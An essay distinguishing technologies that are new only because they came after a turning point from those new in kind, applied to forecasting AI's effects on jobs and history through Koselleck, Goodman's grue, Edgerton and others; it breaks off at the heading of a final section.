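# Two senses in which a technology can be unprecedented: later than a turning point, or different in kind

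## What are the two senses in which a technology can be new?

People often call a powerful new technology, such as artificial intelligence (AI), unprecedented, meaning that earlier technologies are a poor guide to what it will do. This can mean that AI belongs to an unusual period, because it arrived after the Industrial Revolution, or after 1945, when technology had begun to change faster than earlier generations ever saw. It can also mean that AI has some property no earlier technology had, such as the ability to do mental work in place of people. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. Long records of growth and invention can help test the first claim, while testing the second requires comparing AI with particular machines.

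The literature has no established names for these two senses, so the labels used here are only descriptive. A technology has temporal novelty if it is new only in the sense that it came after a given date or turning point. A turning point is a date or short period after which, by some account, change took a different course. A technology has substantive novelty, or novelty in kind, if it has a property that no earlier technology had and that is relevant to the claim being made. The property must be relevant because any device is the first of something if it is described narrowly enough. For example, the first yellow plastic telephone was new under that description, but it gave no reason to change forecasts of employment or war.

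Both claims are easy to find in current writing. Our World in Data, a research website, makes the one about the period. It dates the start of technology to the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago, and says that for nearly all the time since, people grew old with the same technologies they had known as children. Recent generations have instead seen technologies they could not have imagined in their youth become common. This claim is about when we live, so it applies as much to a kettle designed this year as to AI.

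Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, described AI as different in kind at a conference in San Francisco on December 3, 2026. He said that AI is totally different from earlier technologies and that analogies with personal computers, the internet or railroads mislead people (Mint, *Bill Gates calls AI “replacement for human cognition”*). This claim doesn't depend on a date. Three years earlier, Gates had likened AI's disruptions to those of the personal computer and the internet, and had expected society to adapt (Bragg, 2026, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*). The technology itself seems to have changed his mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he looked closely in 2026 at Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, and was shocked to find it in a meaningful sense better than he is at the subject he knows best.

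### Koselleck on "new time"

The closest parallel to this distinction in the scholarly literature is an essay by Reinhart Koselleck, a historian of concepts, on the word *Neuzeit* (literally "new time"), the ordinary German name for the modern period. In the essay, which is part of the collection *Futures Past* (Koselleck 2004, first published in German in 1979), he found three meanings in the phrase *neue Zeit*. It can mean merely that the present is later than what preceded it, much as the Latin *modernus* meant "of today". It can mean that the present is completely different in quality from what went before, and perhaps better. And historians can use it in retrospect to name the period that followed the Middle Ages.

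Every period is the latest one so far, so being the latest does not set a period apart. Koselleck points out that medieval chroniclers added each new event to the record without supposing that it opened a new era. They thought that histories repeat the same structure, or that nothing fundamentally new could happen before the end of the world. The claim that the present was completely different from the past took hold only during the Enlightenment, once Christians had stopped expecting doomsday at any moment and the future looked open. The new period's starting date and name also took time to settle. Cellarius, a textbook writer, divided history into ancient, middle and new in 1685, eighteenth-century historians came to agree that the new period began around 1500, and the earliest use of the compound *Neuzeit* recorded in the Grimm dictionary dates from 1870.

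Contemporaries were quicker to announce a break in their own day. Critics of the historian Heeren complained that he had not begun a "newest time" with the French Revolution. He replied that twentieth-century historians might draw that line but that it was premature in the first quarter of the nineteenth, though the term "newest time" caught on anyway.

Koselleck also noticed that "new time" is an odd name for a period because it refers only to time. Most schemes for dividing up history use what he calls substantial, material or personal criteria, such as a series of metals in the myths, the four world monarchies in the Book of Daniel, or the reigns of a dynasty, so a reader learns something about a period from its name. "New time" only contrasts the period with an "old" time, without indicating what happened in either. He adds that this is why nobody today uses the sequence of Antiquity,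 Middle Ages and modernity without building some substantial conditions into it. "Post-1945 technology" is similarly empty until somebody explains what changed in 1945 and how that change affects the device under discussion.

This does not fit technology exactly, because Koselleck was writing about whole ages, and an age can be completely other without every device in it being so. His larger thesis is also in dispute. As Jung (2011) describes it in *Das Neue der Neuzeit ist ihre Zeit*, Koselleck held that the modern period began when people's experience of time changed, rather than with a particular event or invention. Novelties had upset their expectations so often that they stopped treating past experience as an objection to a different future. If that is right, the habit of dismissing precedent is more than two centuries old, which is a mild reason to be wary when someone does it again.

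The critics Jung discusses doubt how widely this holds. Dieter Langewiesche asked whose everyday life had changed in this way, given that the evidence comes from an educated elite. Jan Marco Sawilla found that the French word *histoire* had come to mean history as a whole by the late seventeenth century, about a hundred years before the German word on which Koselleck had built much of his case. Jung keeps the thesis only as a description of certain kinds of learned discussion. These objections apply to the account of when and where people began to feel that they lived in a new time. They do not affect the three meanings, which require only that people use the phrase in those ways.

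Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a more recent theorist of history, sets a much higher bar for "unprecedented" in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*. He distinguishes a change in a subject's condition from the replacement of that subject by another. A society that grows richer or freer is the same society at a later stage. If a greater-than-human intelligence displaced human beings as the main actors in history, that would not be a stage of human development, and Simon reserves "unprecedented" for changes of this sort. Hardly any technology that is new in kind comes near this standard. Simon leaves aside whether such an event will happen, because he is interested in which futures Western societies find believable. His book is good evidence that many people expect such a break, but it provides no evidence that AI will bring one.

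### Either kind of novelty without the other

Take 1760, a conventional date for the start of the Industrial Revolution in Britain, as the turning point. Technologies then fall into four groups.

| | No new property relevant to its use | A new property relevant to its use |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 1760** | Old London Bridge (finished 1209): stone arches over a river, as Roman engineers had built them | Gunpowder (China, ninth century): the first explosive |
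| **After 1760** | The safety pin (1849): a sprung pin with a guarded point, like a Roman brooch | X-ray imaging (1895): the first sight of the bones in a living body without cutting it open |

Gunpowder was new in kind about nine hundred years before the turning point. The safety pin came well after the turning point but worked much like the clasps on Roman cloaks. A technology's row depends on the date chosen as the turning point. If that date moves to 1945, the safety pin and the X-ray both move into the upper row, although neither has changed.

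The columns are steadier, but they depend on the claim. A safety pin holds cloth together as a brooch does, but it is also a single length of bent wire that a machine can make for almost nothing. For a claim about the price of fastenings, that might well count as a new property. We therefore can't say whether a technology is new in kind without specifying in what respect.

AI came after the turning point whichever of the usual dates one chooses, so the dispute is about whether it differs in kind. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, disagrees with Gates in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025). It argues that AI is not fundamentally unique and that past innovations, the growth of the digital industry and the long history of AI research all show the same gradual pattern. It compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, which are used in most sectors, keep improving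 and prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. ITIF counts about half a dozen major ones in modern times.

ITIF was arguing against strict regulation, and it wrote in September 2025, before the advances that changed Gates's mind. The bigger difficulty is that AI may be a general-purpose technology, like steam and electricity, and still have a property that none of the others has. Electricity, for example, could do things that steam could not.

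### Trends, jumps and takeoff

A trend is the path that some measure has followed over time, such as the highest speed any vehicle has reached. In an invented example, the record rises by 2 kilometres per hour every year for decades, then by 42 in a single year. It is now 40 kilometres per hour above the old trend, at a speed it would have reached twenty years later at the old pace. A sudden jump above the past trend is called a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. Researchers have measured discontinuities in real records this way.

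Now suppose there is no jump, but from some date the record climbs by 6 kilometres per hour a year. This is a change of growth rate, a lasting shift in how fast a measure improves, which can happen with or without a jump. After ten years the record is again 40 kilometres per hour above the old line. Someone with only the readings from the start and end of those ten years could not tell this case from a single jump followed by growth at the old pace.

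Both patterns differ from newness in kind. A builder with an enormous budget can beat a trend by decades by making a much bigger version of the usual thing. The first powered aeroplanes were plainly a new kind of machine, but they flew more slowly than an express train and so did not raise the speed record. A turning point is closer to a change of growth rate, provided the change appears across many measures at about the same date.

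Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, unlike a chess program, which excels at only one. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It could take weeks or decades, and it is called discontinuous if it happens in a sudden jump. The usual argument for a fast takeoff, which Simon describes under the name "intelligence explosion", is that a system more intelligent than people could upgrade itself and design still more intelligent successors, at an increasing pace. This argument forecasts a trend from a property of the technology, so someone could accept that AI will have the property and still doubt that the jump will happen.

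### Which past cases a forecaster may use

Forecasters often start with a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a base rate. If a certain kind of building project ran over budget in 30 of 40 past cases, the base rate is 75 per cent, and a forecast for the next project starts there. This depends on the new case being enough like the old ones. Calling a technology unprecedented denies that similarity, and which past cases it rules out depends on which of the two senses of the word is meant.

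According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates accepts that past breakthroughs created more jobs than they eliminated, and he cannot believe that industry boosters expect the same again. If AI is new only in coming after a turning point, such as 1760, a forecaster can still compare it with the power loom, the tractor and the spreadsheet, and might lose very little by leaving out the medieval plough. If AI is different in kind in a way that matters for jobs, the forecaster may have to leave out the tractor and the spreadsheet too, however recent they are.

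Gates gave his reasons in an August 2026 essay. As *Bill Gates Warns 'AI Transition Will Be One Of History's Most Turbulent Periods'* (The Free Press Journal) summarised it, earlier transitions created new categories of work that needed human judgement, whereas AI can substitute directly for human cognition in law, medicine, software and other fields. This is the right form for a claim that a technology is new in kind, because it includes both a property and an explanation of how that property would stop the process that produced the reassuring record, in which workers displaced by machines moved into jobs that machines could not do. Whether AI has the property to that extent is a factual question. Even if it does, forecasters have only lost a reason to expect employment to recover, and they would need a separate reason to expect that it won't.

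His other reason was speed, since the AI transition would take roughly a decade and past ones took several generations. Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber technology policy at Oxford, also cites speed, along with scale, in warning that comparisons with the Industrial Revolution give a false sense of security, as Cybernews reported in *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. But speed is a matter of degree, and it varied among past transitions. A forecaster can check whether workers fared worse in the faster ones and extend the pattern to AI, with more doubt the further AI lies outside the past range. AI's speed therefore justifies wider error bars but is a weak reason to discard the past cases.

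Gates ruled out every analogy with computers, the internet and railroads, which goes further than his reasons justify. A new property makes past cases a poor guide only to the questions it affects. AI's ability to do mental work matters a great deal for lawyers' wages, but much less for how long a power company takes to connect a data centre to the grid. The record of earlier factories and power lines is still a sensible place to start when estimating that delay.

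## Does coming after a turning point make a technology different?

Suppose a forecaster accepts that 1945 was a turning point, and all she knows about a certain machine is that it will go on sale next year. To infer that it will behave differently from the machines of 1900, she needs a further premise that connects the date with the behaviour. People make the same inference whenever they set an old case aside because "the world has changed since then", and they usually leave that premise out.

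### The grue problem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how little we can infer from a date without such a premise. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue" for things that are green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. Suppose the time is midnight at the end of this year. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the emeralds that miners dig up next year will be green if the first statement is true and blue if the second is. No emerald has to change colour, because the blue ones would have been blue all along, underground.

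Nobody expects blue emeralds in January. Goodman's point was that the observations alone can't explain why not.

The same trick works with machines. Suppose every labour-saving machine so far has been "job-safe", meaning that a generation later there were at least as many jobs as before. We can call a machine "job-grue" if it arrived before 2027 and is job-safe, or arrives later and destroys jobs for good. The record fits "all machines are job-grue" exactly as well as "all machines are job-safe". It would fit just as well if we changed the date in the definition to 2031, or changed the definition so that later machines double the number of jobs. Without some further reason, there is no more evidence for one of these dates than for another.

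Goodman anticipated the objection that a property like job-grue is bogus because its definition mentions a date. He added a partner word, "bleen", for things that are examined before the chosen time and are blue, or are not examined before then and are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the time, otherwise bleen".

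If the record alone can't show that machines will destroy jobs from 2027 onwards, it also can't show that they will carry on as before. Both claims are projections that need grounds.

Goodman proposed that "green" is a better word than "grue" to use in new predictions because people have used it in far more past ones. This seems a poor guide for technology, because people have been making predictions about "modern" things for centuries, so a term defined only by a date might well pass the test.

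*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren 2021) defends a more useful reply, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Jackson. An examined green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue, because an unexamined green stone isn't grue. This is why we can extend "green", but not "grue", from the examined stones to the others.

Critics answer that a believer in grue can say the reverse, that without the examination the stone would have been grue, and therefore blue. Warren thinks she could mean either of two things. She may be making a factual claim, that the colour of emeralds depends on human inspection. Nearly everything we know about physics and chemistry is evidence against this, and we are entitled to use that knowledge when someone proposes a strange new predicate. Or she may agree with us about all the facts but judge that a world where this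 stone is blue is more like ours than one where it is green. Then she means something else by "similar", and so by "would have been", and the disagreement is only about words.

Jackson's question, applied to a machine, is whether it would have behaved differently if it had arrived before the turning point. The safety pin would have held cloth just as well in 1749 as it did in 1849, so the date made no difference. Some machines would have behaved differently, and something present on only one side of the turning point must explain why.

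Warren's answer to the critics works less well here, though, because we know a great deal about why emeralds are green and much less about why economies have found new work for displaced workers. Someone who says that the power loom would have destroyed jobs for good if it had arrived in 2027 may be wrong, but her claim doesn't contradict anything as well established as the chemistry of emeralds. Jackson's question is the right one, but often nobody can answer it with much confidence.

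### What a date can stand in for

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In 1950 a worm could not have spread, because the few computers that existed were not connected. By 2000 the same sort of program could reach millions of machines. That reach is a relational property, one that a technology has only because of its surroundings. Similarly, a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, without any change in herself.

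The best argument for using dates is that "after 1945" or "after the Industrial Revolution" can be shorthand for conditions that change what a device can do. Organised science provides thousands of trained people who can improve a new device within a few years. Global networks can carry it, or its effects, to every continent. Existing weapons can turn a small fault into a large disaster. A forecaster who can't observe such conditions directly can reasonably use the date as a proxy, as a doctor uses a patient's age when there is no scan of the arteries.

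Even people who distrust talk of new epochs find the weapons hard to dismiss. Schiemann (2011), in *An Epoch-Making Change in the Development of Science?*, rejects most claims of a recent break in science, but he grants that scientific technology could not threaten human survival worldwide before the twentieth century.

One example is the claim that a false alarm in an air-defence system is far more dangerous after 1945 than before. In September 1939, three days into the war, a false alarm sent up British fighters, which shot down two of their own side's aircraft and killed a pilot. In October 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a large missile attack, an error that might have killed many millions of people. The officers on duty doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

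The difference exists because two hostile states have nuclear weapons that they can launch within minutes of a warning. In 1947, after the turning point, a false alarm could not have started a nuclear exchange because only the United States had the bomb. Today, a false alarm in a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear enemy is about as dangerous as it was in 1939. If the nuclear powers took their missiles off alert, the danger would fall, even though the date would still be later than 1945. In all of these cases the danger depends on the condition, so a forecaster who knows whether it holds learns nothing more from the date.

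The conditions affect old technologies as well as new ones. A radar built before the missiles existed becomes more dangerous when the missiles arrive, even though the radar itself hasn't changed. Air travel gives worldwide reach to measles, a very old disease, just as it would to a virus from a laboratory. The relevant group is therefore everything in use while the condition holds, not just what was invented after the turning point. This group includes many old things that a forecaster can learn from. If she wants to know how fast a new virus could spread through the world's airports, the recent spread of measles is good evidence.

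### Simon's "unprecedented change"

A list of conditions may seem to understate what has happened since 1945. Simon (2018) goes much further, claiming in *History Begins in the Future* that the coming change would replace the subject of history and not merely alter its circumstances. The essay contrasts two pictures of how things change. Enlightenment philosophers saw history as the development of one subject, such as humanity or reason, towards the fulfilment of something already present in it. A campaign for women's suffrage still fits this picture, since it extends to more people what some already have. In the picture that has spread since the Second World War, a new subject comes into existence without having grown out of anything earlier, and it displaces the old one.

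Simon's examples include nuclear war, runaway climate change and machines more intelligent than people. He describes each as a point of no return, after which human beings are expected to lose control over their own condition. He does not think all such prospects are catastrophes, since he also includes settlements on Mars and cures through gene editing.

Simon explicitly uses "unprecedented" to describe how we perceive a change, not the change itself, so he can leave aside whether the expected changes will happen. In his account, the years after 1945 are when people began to expect a certain kind of future, not when machines began to behave differently. If he were describing events, his account would be a very strong reason to set old cases aside. He compares this expectation to the Enlightenment belief that human societies could be perfected, which shaped how people thought about history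 whether or not any society became perfect. The comparison is apt, and it should also worry anyone who wants to use his work as a forecast, since an expectation can dominate a culture for a century and still fail to come true.

Simon also objects to searching for precedents at all, because he thinks it makes new things look tame. His example is a debate about the Anthropocene, the proposed name for the period in which humans alter the planet on a geological scale. Scholars have dated its start to the steam engine, the beginnings of farming, or hunters who wiped out large animals eleven thousand years ago. Simon remarks that telling delegates at a climate conference that they have been living in the Anthropocene for eleven thousand years is hardly an adequate response to a call for action.

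Simon has a point, because we can't judge how fast the planet is warming now from an early origin. That makes it the wrong precedent for this question, but other precedents can still be useful. Simon ends up wanting some himself, since he concedes that nobody can make sense of something utterly unfamiliar and proposes that we see the past, too, as a series of unprecedented changes. Those changes form a reference class, though an odd one, and a forecaster could reasonably ask how the earlier ones turned out.

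### Did science enter a new epoch around 1980?

If science itself had become a different activity at some date, every later invention would come out of a new kind of research, and the date would be shorthand for that very general condition. Several scholars have said that this happened within living memory. Nordmann, Radder and Schiemann (2011) introduced the idea as the "epochal break thesis" in *Science after the End of Science?*, part of a volume of essays on it, though they disagree with one another about whether it is true.

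The best-known version comes from Michael Gibbons and colleagues, who wrote in 1994 of a shift from "Mode 1" to "Mode 2". In Mode 1, academics pursue science on the Newtonian model within their disciplines. In Mode 2, universities, firms, governments and the public all take part in research that centres on a practical application. Gibbons's group attributed the rise of Mode 2 to the growing number of trained scientists and the growth in technical means after the Second World War, and held that it differs from Mode 1 in nearly every respect.

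Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a "post-normal science" for problems like the ecological crisis, where theory gives only partial understanding, values conflict, the stakes are high and a decision can't wait. They meant it as a break with a kind of science that goes back to antiquity, which is a bigger claim than the one about Mode 2.

The historian Paul Forman gave the most precise date, around 1980. As Schiemann reports his argument, the West had ranked science above technology for two thousand years until a "sudden and drastic shift" reversed the order. Forman was writing about what people assumed when they used the two words, and considered the actual relationship between science and technology relatively unimportant to his case. His thesis, like Simon's, is therefore mainly about how attitudes changed.

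Schiemann's main objection in *We Are Not Witnesses to a New Scientific Revolution* (2011) is that the supposedly new features are old. He argues that science began to become entangled with the needs of society in the nineteenth century, when governments paid for laboratories and researchers tied their work to its technical uses. Hermann von Helmholtz and others were by then giving up the ancient ideal of a complete and final system of truth, so uncertainty was not new in the 1980s either. Schiemann adds that research units at Germany's technical universities were working closely with industry in the 1880s. The Mode 2 theorists themselves trace some of Mode 2's features to the nineteenth century, and he asks why the break should not start then too.

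Peter Taylor gives even earlier examples in a review of *Science Transformed?*, the volume in which this debate appeared. In 1669 Isaac Newton wrote instructions for a colleague about to travel in Europe, asking him to study how ships were steered, survey the fortresses he came across, learn how people got metals from ores, and find out whether certain rivers in Bohemia and Hungary carried gold. In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 set up colleges that began a tradition of government-funded agricultural research, some eighty years before the large wartime and postwar growth in federal money for science. Who pays for a field is therefore probably a better predictor than the decade of whether it will follow practical demands. Taylor leaves open whether the influence of practical interests is increasing, and thinks historians would find it hard to devise a method that could show it.

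The old forms of science have also survived. Gibbons's group says that Mode 1 continues alongside Mode 2, and Funtowicz and Ravetz say much the same about normal science. Schiemann points out that scientists still train for years in special institutions and acquire a competence that outsiders can't match, so the boundary between science and society is more porous but still exists.

Schiemann's last argument is that epochal changes in science are too gradual to be called breaks. His example is the rise of modern science in the early modern period, which most historians accept as epochal. It started in a few fields, chiefly astronomy, mechanics and optics, and took a long time to affect the rest. He infers that epochal changes begin in one part of science, spread slowly and are "at best partially discontinuous". People living through such a change are also badly placed to recognise it. Forman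 also dates the change about twenty years after the cause he cites, the cultural revolt of the 1960s, and doesn't explain the delay.

The nineteenth-century evidence is stronger than the argument about pace, because it concerns particular features that we can date. The argument about pace draws a general rule from a single agreed case, and a second epochal change might not resemble the first. Schiemann does allow that some things have changed. He leaves open whether the nineteenth-century transformation was epochal, and he thinks public argument about the social use of science took shape so quickly after 1970 that "discontinuity" may be a fair word for it.

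Alfred Nordmann's defence, in *The Age of Technoscience* (2011), concedes that there has been no radical discontinuity in what researchers do from day to day. He thinks the purpose of the work has changed. Scientists used to look for lasting truths about nature, so they tried to separate nature's contribution to an experiment from their own. In what he calls technoscience, researchers want to show that they can control something, and they neither need to make that separation nor can.

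Nordmann says that the break is visible only from a middle distance. Very close up, one sees only many different disciplines, and from far away everyone seems to be fitting models to phenomena. He admits that he can't compel anyone to adopt his viewpoint, but adds that people who deny the break have already settled happily into the age of technoscience. This treats disagreement as further evidence of the break, so it is hard to see what an opponent could say against him.

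His case is stronger for the things that researchers study, where he finds the division "pretty clear". A carbon nanotube or a genetically engineered animal has both natural and artificial properties. One of his examples elsewhere was the OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse genetically altered to be prone to breast cancer. Schiemann replies that even a layperson can recognize it as an animal that people have badly damaged but did not create. Moravian sheep breeders, who according to Taylor had made heredity their central research goal by the 1830s, were also working on animals that were partly the result of human choices.

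The dispute about the mouse concerns a property of the mouse, which a biologist could look for without knowing the year. Nordmann also says that technoscientific knowledge may well be more robust and reliable than the older kind. He fears losing science's link with the Enlightenment and its organised scepticism. Someone could accept all of this and still have no reason to expect a pump or vaccine from 1990 to surprise us in ways that one from 1970 did not.

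### Invention and use

Even if a turning point is sound, it is unclear which technologies come after it, because a technology can be dated by when it was invented or by when it came into use. *From innovation to use* (Edgerton, 1999) complains that most English-language history of technology is really about innovation and confuses innovation with technology. It quotes the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who found that historians kept asking who did something first and paid hardly any attention to how fast new techniques entered production.

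A technology may not be widely used until long after its invention. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the influenza of 1918 spread around the world by ship and train because hardly anyone travelled by air. Mass air travel came decades later. The aeroplane therefore came well before 1945 if dated by its invention, but well after if dated by its effect on the spread of disease.

Old technologies also stay in use beside new ones. In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, Shapin summarises Edgerton's view that a technology's significance rarely matches its novelty, and that the technologies we notice most are often less important than the ones we don't. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 is famous for its tanks, but it also took more than half a million horses. Someone who assumed that an army in "the age of the tank" moved its supplies by motor vehicle would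 have been badly wrong.

If a turning point is dated by use rather than invention, it may also fall in different decades in different places. Edgerton, in *Creole technologies and global histories*, starts from the Uruguayan writer Eduardo Galeano's remark that the goddess Technology doesn't speak Spanish, and says that historians in many parts of the world hear something similar about their own countries. But a country with few famous inventors can still use many machines.

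Edgerton's argument has limits. Some technologies matter long before they are common. The two atomic bombs dropped in August 1945 changed governments' calculations, although no state has used one in war since. The delay before wide use also varies, and software can reach its users within hours of release. But where a technology's effects come through wide use, as with disease and air travel, a turning point based on invention dates may be decades too early.

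Nordmann, who believes in a break himself, remarks that modern thinkers proclaimed turning points liberally, and recalls that Goethe declared a new era after witnessing a battle that is now all but forgotten. If people announce a new era in every generation, another announcement is weak evidence for or against a real change, because we would expect to hear it either way. Simon dislikes it when historians answer present worries about technology by pointing out that medieval people worried about novelty too. He is right that this can't settle any particular case, since the medieval worries are evidence about how people react to new machines, not about what a given machine can do.

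## Which properties would make a technology new in kind?

A machine has only a few dates but many properties, so someone who wants to call it new or old can nearly always find a true description that supports the claim. Any device is new if it is described narrowly enough, as with the yellow plastic telephone. A broad enough description removes the novelty, since a language model, a program that produces text after training on a great deal of it, is a tool that saves people effort, as the stone axe was. A company can therefore tell investors that its product is like nothing before it and tell a regulator that it is just another office tool, without lying.

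Counting the properties a new machine shares with old ones can't settle whether it is new in kind, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. Suppose we represent each property of a power loom, a tractor and a language model by the set of machines that have it. Three machines give eight possible sets, including the empty one. The loom and the tractor appear together in exactly two of them, the set of just those two and the set of all three. The same is true of the other two pairs. In general, N things give 2^N sets, and any two things appear together in 2^(N−2) of them, so by this count every machine resembles every other equally. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that the odd duckling has as much in common with any of the others as they have with each other.

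The count includes contrived properties such as "being a loom or a language model". We can exclude them only by deciding that some properties matter more than others, and we were supposed to settle that by counting.

Goodman, who devised the grue emerald example, made a related point in 1972 about luggage at an airport. The pilot cares how much each bag weighs and the passengers care whose it is, so they will disagree about which bags are alike, and neither is wrong. A forecaster cares about some effect she expects a technology to have, so the properties that matter to her are the ones that bear on that effect.

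### A test with three parts

Suppose someone argues that past cases are no guide to a technology's effect because the technology has a new property. The property supports that argument if no earlier case had it, it would cause the predicted effect, and it isn't just more of something earlier cases already had. The earlier cases should include animals, crops and institutions as well as machines, since we can learn from those too.

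Whether the atomic bomb was new in kind depends on which property is considered. On the night of March 9, 1945, about 280 American bombers burned down much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. Air forces could therefore already destroy a city in one night, but the atomic bomb let a single aircraft do it. Fighters that shot down nine in ten bombers would have saved most of Tokyo, whereas one bomber that gets past them with an atomic bomb can still destroy a city.

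A larger amount can make a technology new in kind if the effect changes at a threshold that no earlier case had crossed. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, while a conventional bomber carried less than ten tons of bombs. In one respect this was only a difference in amount, but the bomb crossed the threshold of explosive force needed to destroy a city. If an effect has instead grown smoothly with the amount, a forecaster can extend the pattern.

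A claimed threshold should have independent evidence, because otherwise a writer can place it wherever it suits the argument. Physicists had such evidence for the atomic bomb. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out, but in a large enough lump, each splitting atom causes more than one other to split on average. Physicists could estimate the critical mass, above which this happens, before anyone had assembled one.

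### New methods and new principles

Scholars of innovation have usually wanted a definition of newness to help governments spot promising technologies early. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) compared twelve earlier definitions of the term. Only two explicitly included novelty, while nine included a large impact, so people seem to call a technology "emerging" mainly because they expect it to have a large impact.

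Rotolo and colleagues include "radical novelty" in their definition of an emerging technology, along with fast growth, coherence, prominent impact and uncertainty. A technology can be radically novel in its method or in its function. An electric car does the same job as a petrol car but works on a different basic principle. An old technology can also become radically novel by moving into a new field of use. Wireless began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It then let people exchange messages with lighthouses that no telegraph cable could reach, and later carried voices and eventually computer data. Each time, it looked radically new to the people who began using it. Official definitions are often just as broad. *Emerging Technology*, a page of definitions from Cambridge University's Institute for Manufacturing, includes two that cover established technologies in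 new applications, one from the US Government Accountability Office and one from the World Economic Forum.

This is sensible for a ministry that wants to know what is about to change in shipping, but it is too broad for deciding which precedents to drop. When ships first carried wireless, crews out of sight of land could call for help for the first time, so records of earlier shipwrecks became a poor guide to who would survive the next one. But engineers could still learn from the stations on shore how far the signal would carry. Rotolo and colleagues also expect radical novelty to fade as a technology matures and rivals with other principles appear, which makes their concept partly one of temporal novelty. In the sense used here, later developments cannot change the fact that X-ray imaging was new in kind in 1895.

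The economist W. Brian Arthur describes a technology as a set of components arranged to exploit a principle for some purpose. In his account, an invention is radical if it serves that purpose through a new principle. *Measuring technological novelty with patent-based indicators* (Verhoeven, Bakker and Veugelers, 2015) uses his example of the turbojet. Earlier aircraft engines turned a propeller, whereas a turbojet compresses the incoming air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards. Decades of smaller improvements then made jets far better and allowed aviation to grow enormously.

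Whether the turbojet was new in kind also depends on how finely it is described. Propellers and turbojets both drive an aircraft forward by pushing air backwards, so at that level of description they share a principle. A finer description is useful because a propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound, a limit the turbojet largely escapes. The turbojet was therefore new in kind for a claim about how fast people would fly, but closer to more of the same for a claim about how much runway an airport needs.

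A new principle is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a new effect. The shipping container, which entered service in 1956, is a steel box that required no new physics, but it made freight much cheaper because dockers no longer had to load a ship piece by piece. An absorption refrigerator moves its coolant with heat instead of a compressor, but it doesn't keep milk fresh any longer than a refrigerator with a compressor does.

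Verhoeven and colleagues argue that novelty should be judged separately from later impact. Most studies identify radical inventions by their success, so they miss new ideas that failed, and they may credit a successful refinement instead of the invention that introduced the principle. Likewise, neither a large effect nor a slow start would prove whether AI was different in kind.

### General-purpose and transformative technologies

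In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the three marks of a general-purpose technology: wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions in other sectors. None of these requires the technology to be unlike its predecessors, so applying the label to AI gives a forecaster more precedents.

The marks are hard to apply to AI. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it is particularly difficult to measure how widely firms use AI, because engineers can build it into almost any other technology and it has no sector of its own with clear boundaries. They add that the theory does not easily explain where general-purpose technologies come from, because economists mostly model them as arriving from outside the economy. That gap matters more if AI helps to invent its successors.

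In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) try to make more precise the common claim that AI will "transform" society. They start from practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. They then sort such changes into three levels by how broad and extreme they are. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would shift the basic measures of human welfare as much as the farming or industrial revolutions did.

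These levels are a good way to make a prediction definite, but they classify effects and don't identify any new property. A technology that isn't very novel can still cause an irreversible change. One of their examples is the QWERTY keyboard, first patented in 1878, which nearly everybody still uses although many people think other layouts are better. Every level also has a historical analogue, so even the most extreme AI on their scale would not have an unprecedented effect.

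No single technology seems to have produced a change at the highest level, because clusters of technologies lay behind both revolutions. They suggest that AI is arguably unique because it is an underlying method that yields a whole cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. But electricity also yielded a cluster, of lamps, motors and telephones. If AI differs from electricity here, the difference must be in what its technologies can do.

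### Self-replication

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed a much narrower criterion in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A factory that makes one machine an hour has made 20 after 20 hours. If a single machine copies itself every hour and each copy does the same, there are more than a million after 20 hours. Self-copying clearly could cause the effect Joy feared, because the damage would no longer depend on how much work the maker put in.

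Self-replication also appears in earlier cases. In 1803 a Spanish expedition carried smallpox vaccine across the Atlantic by passing the live cowpox virus from one orphan boy's arm to the next. In 1859 a settler in Australia released about two dozen rabbits, and within decades they had overrun much of the continent. In 1950 the authorities released a virus that killed most of the rabbits, but the survivors became resistant. The first computer worm to spread widely, in 1988, infected an estimated 6,000 machines, partly because its author had misjudged how fast it would copy itself.

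When Joy wrote, nobody had built a non-living machine that makes copies of itself from raw materials. Even for this narrower property, the rabbits are useful evidence that people release replicators carelessly and struggle to remove them. But they are poor evidence about what would stop such a machine, because food and disease limit rabbits and might not limit it.

### Four candidate properties of AI

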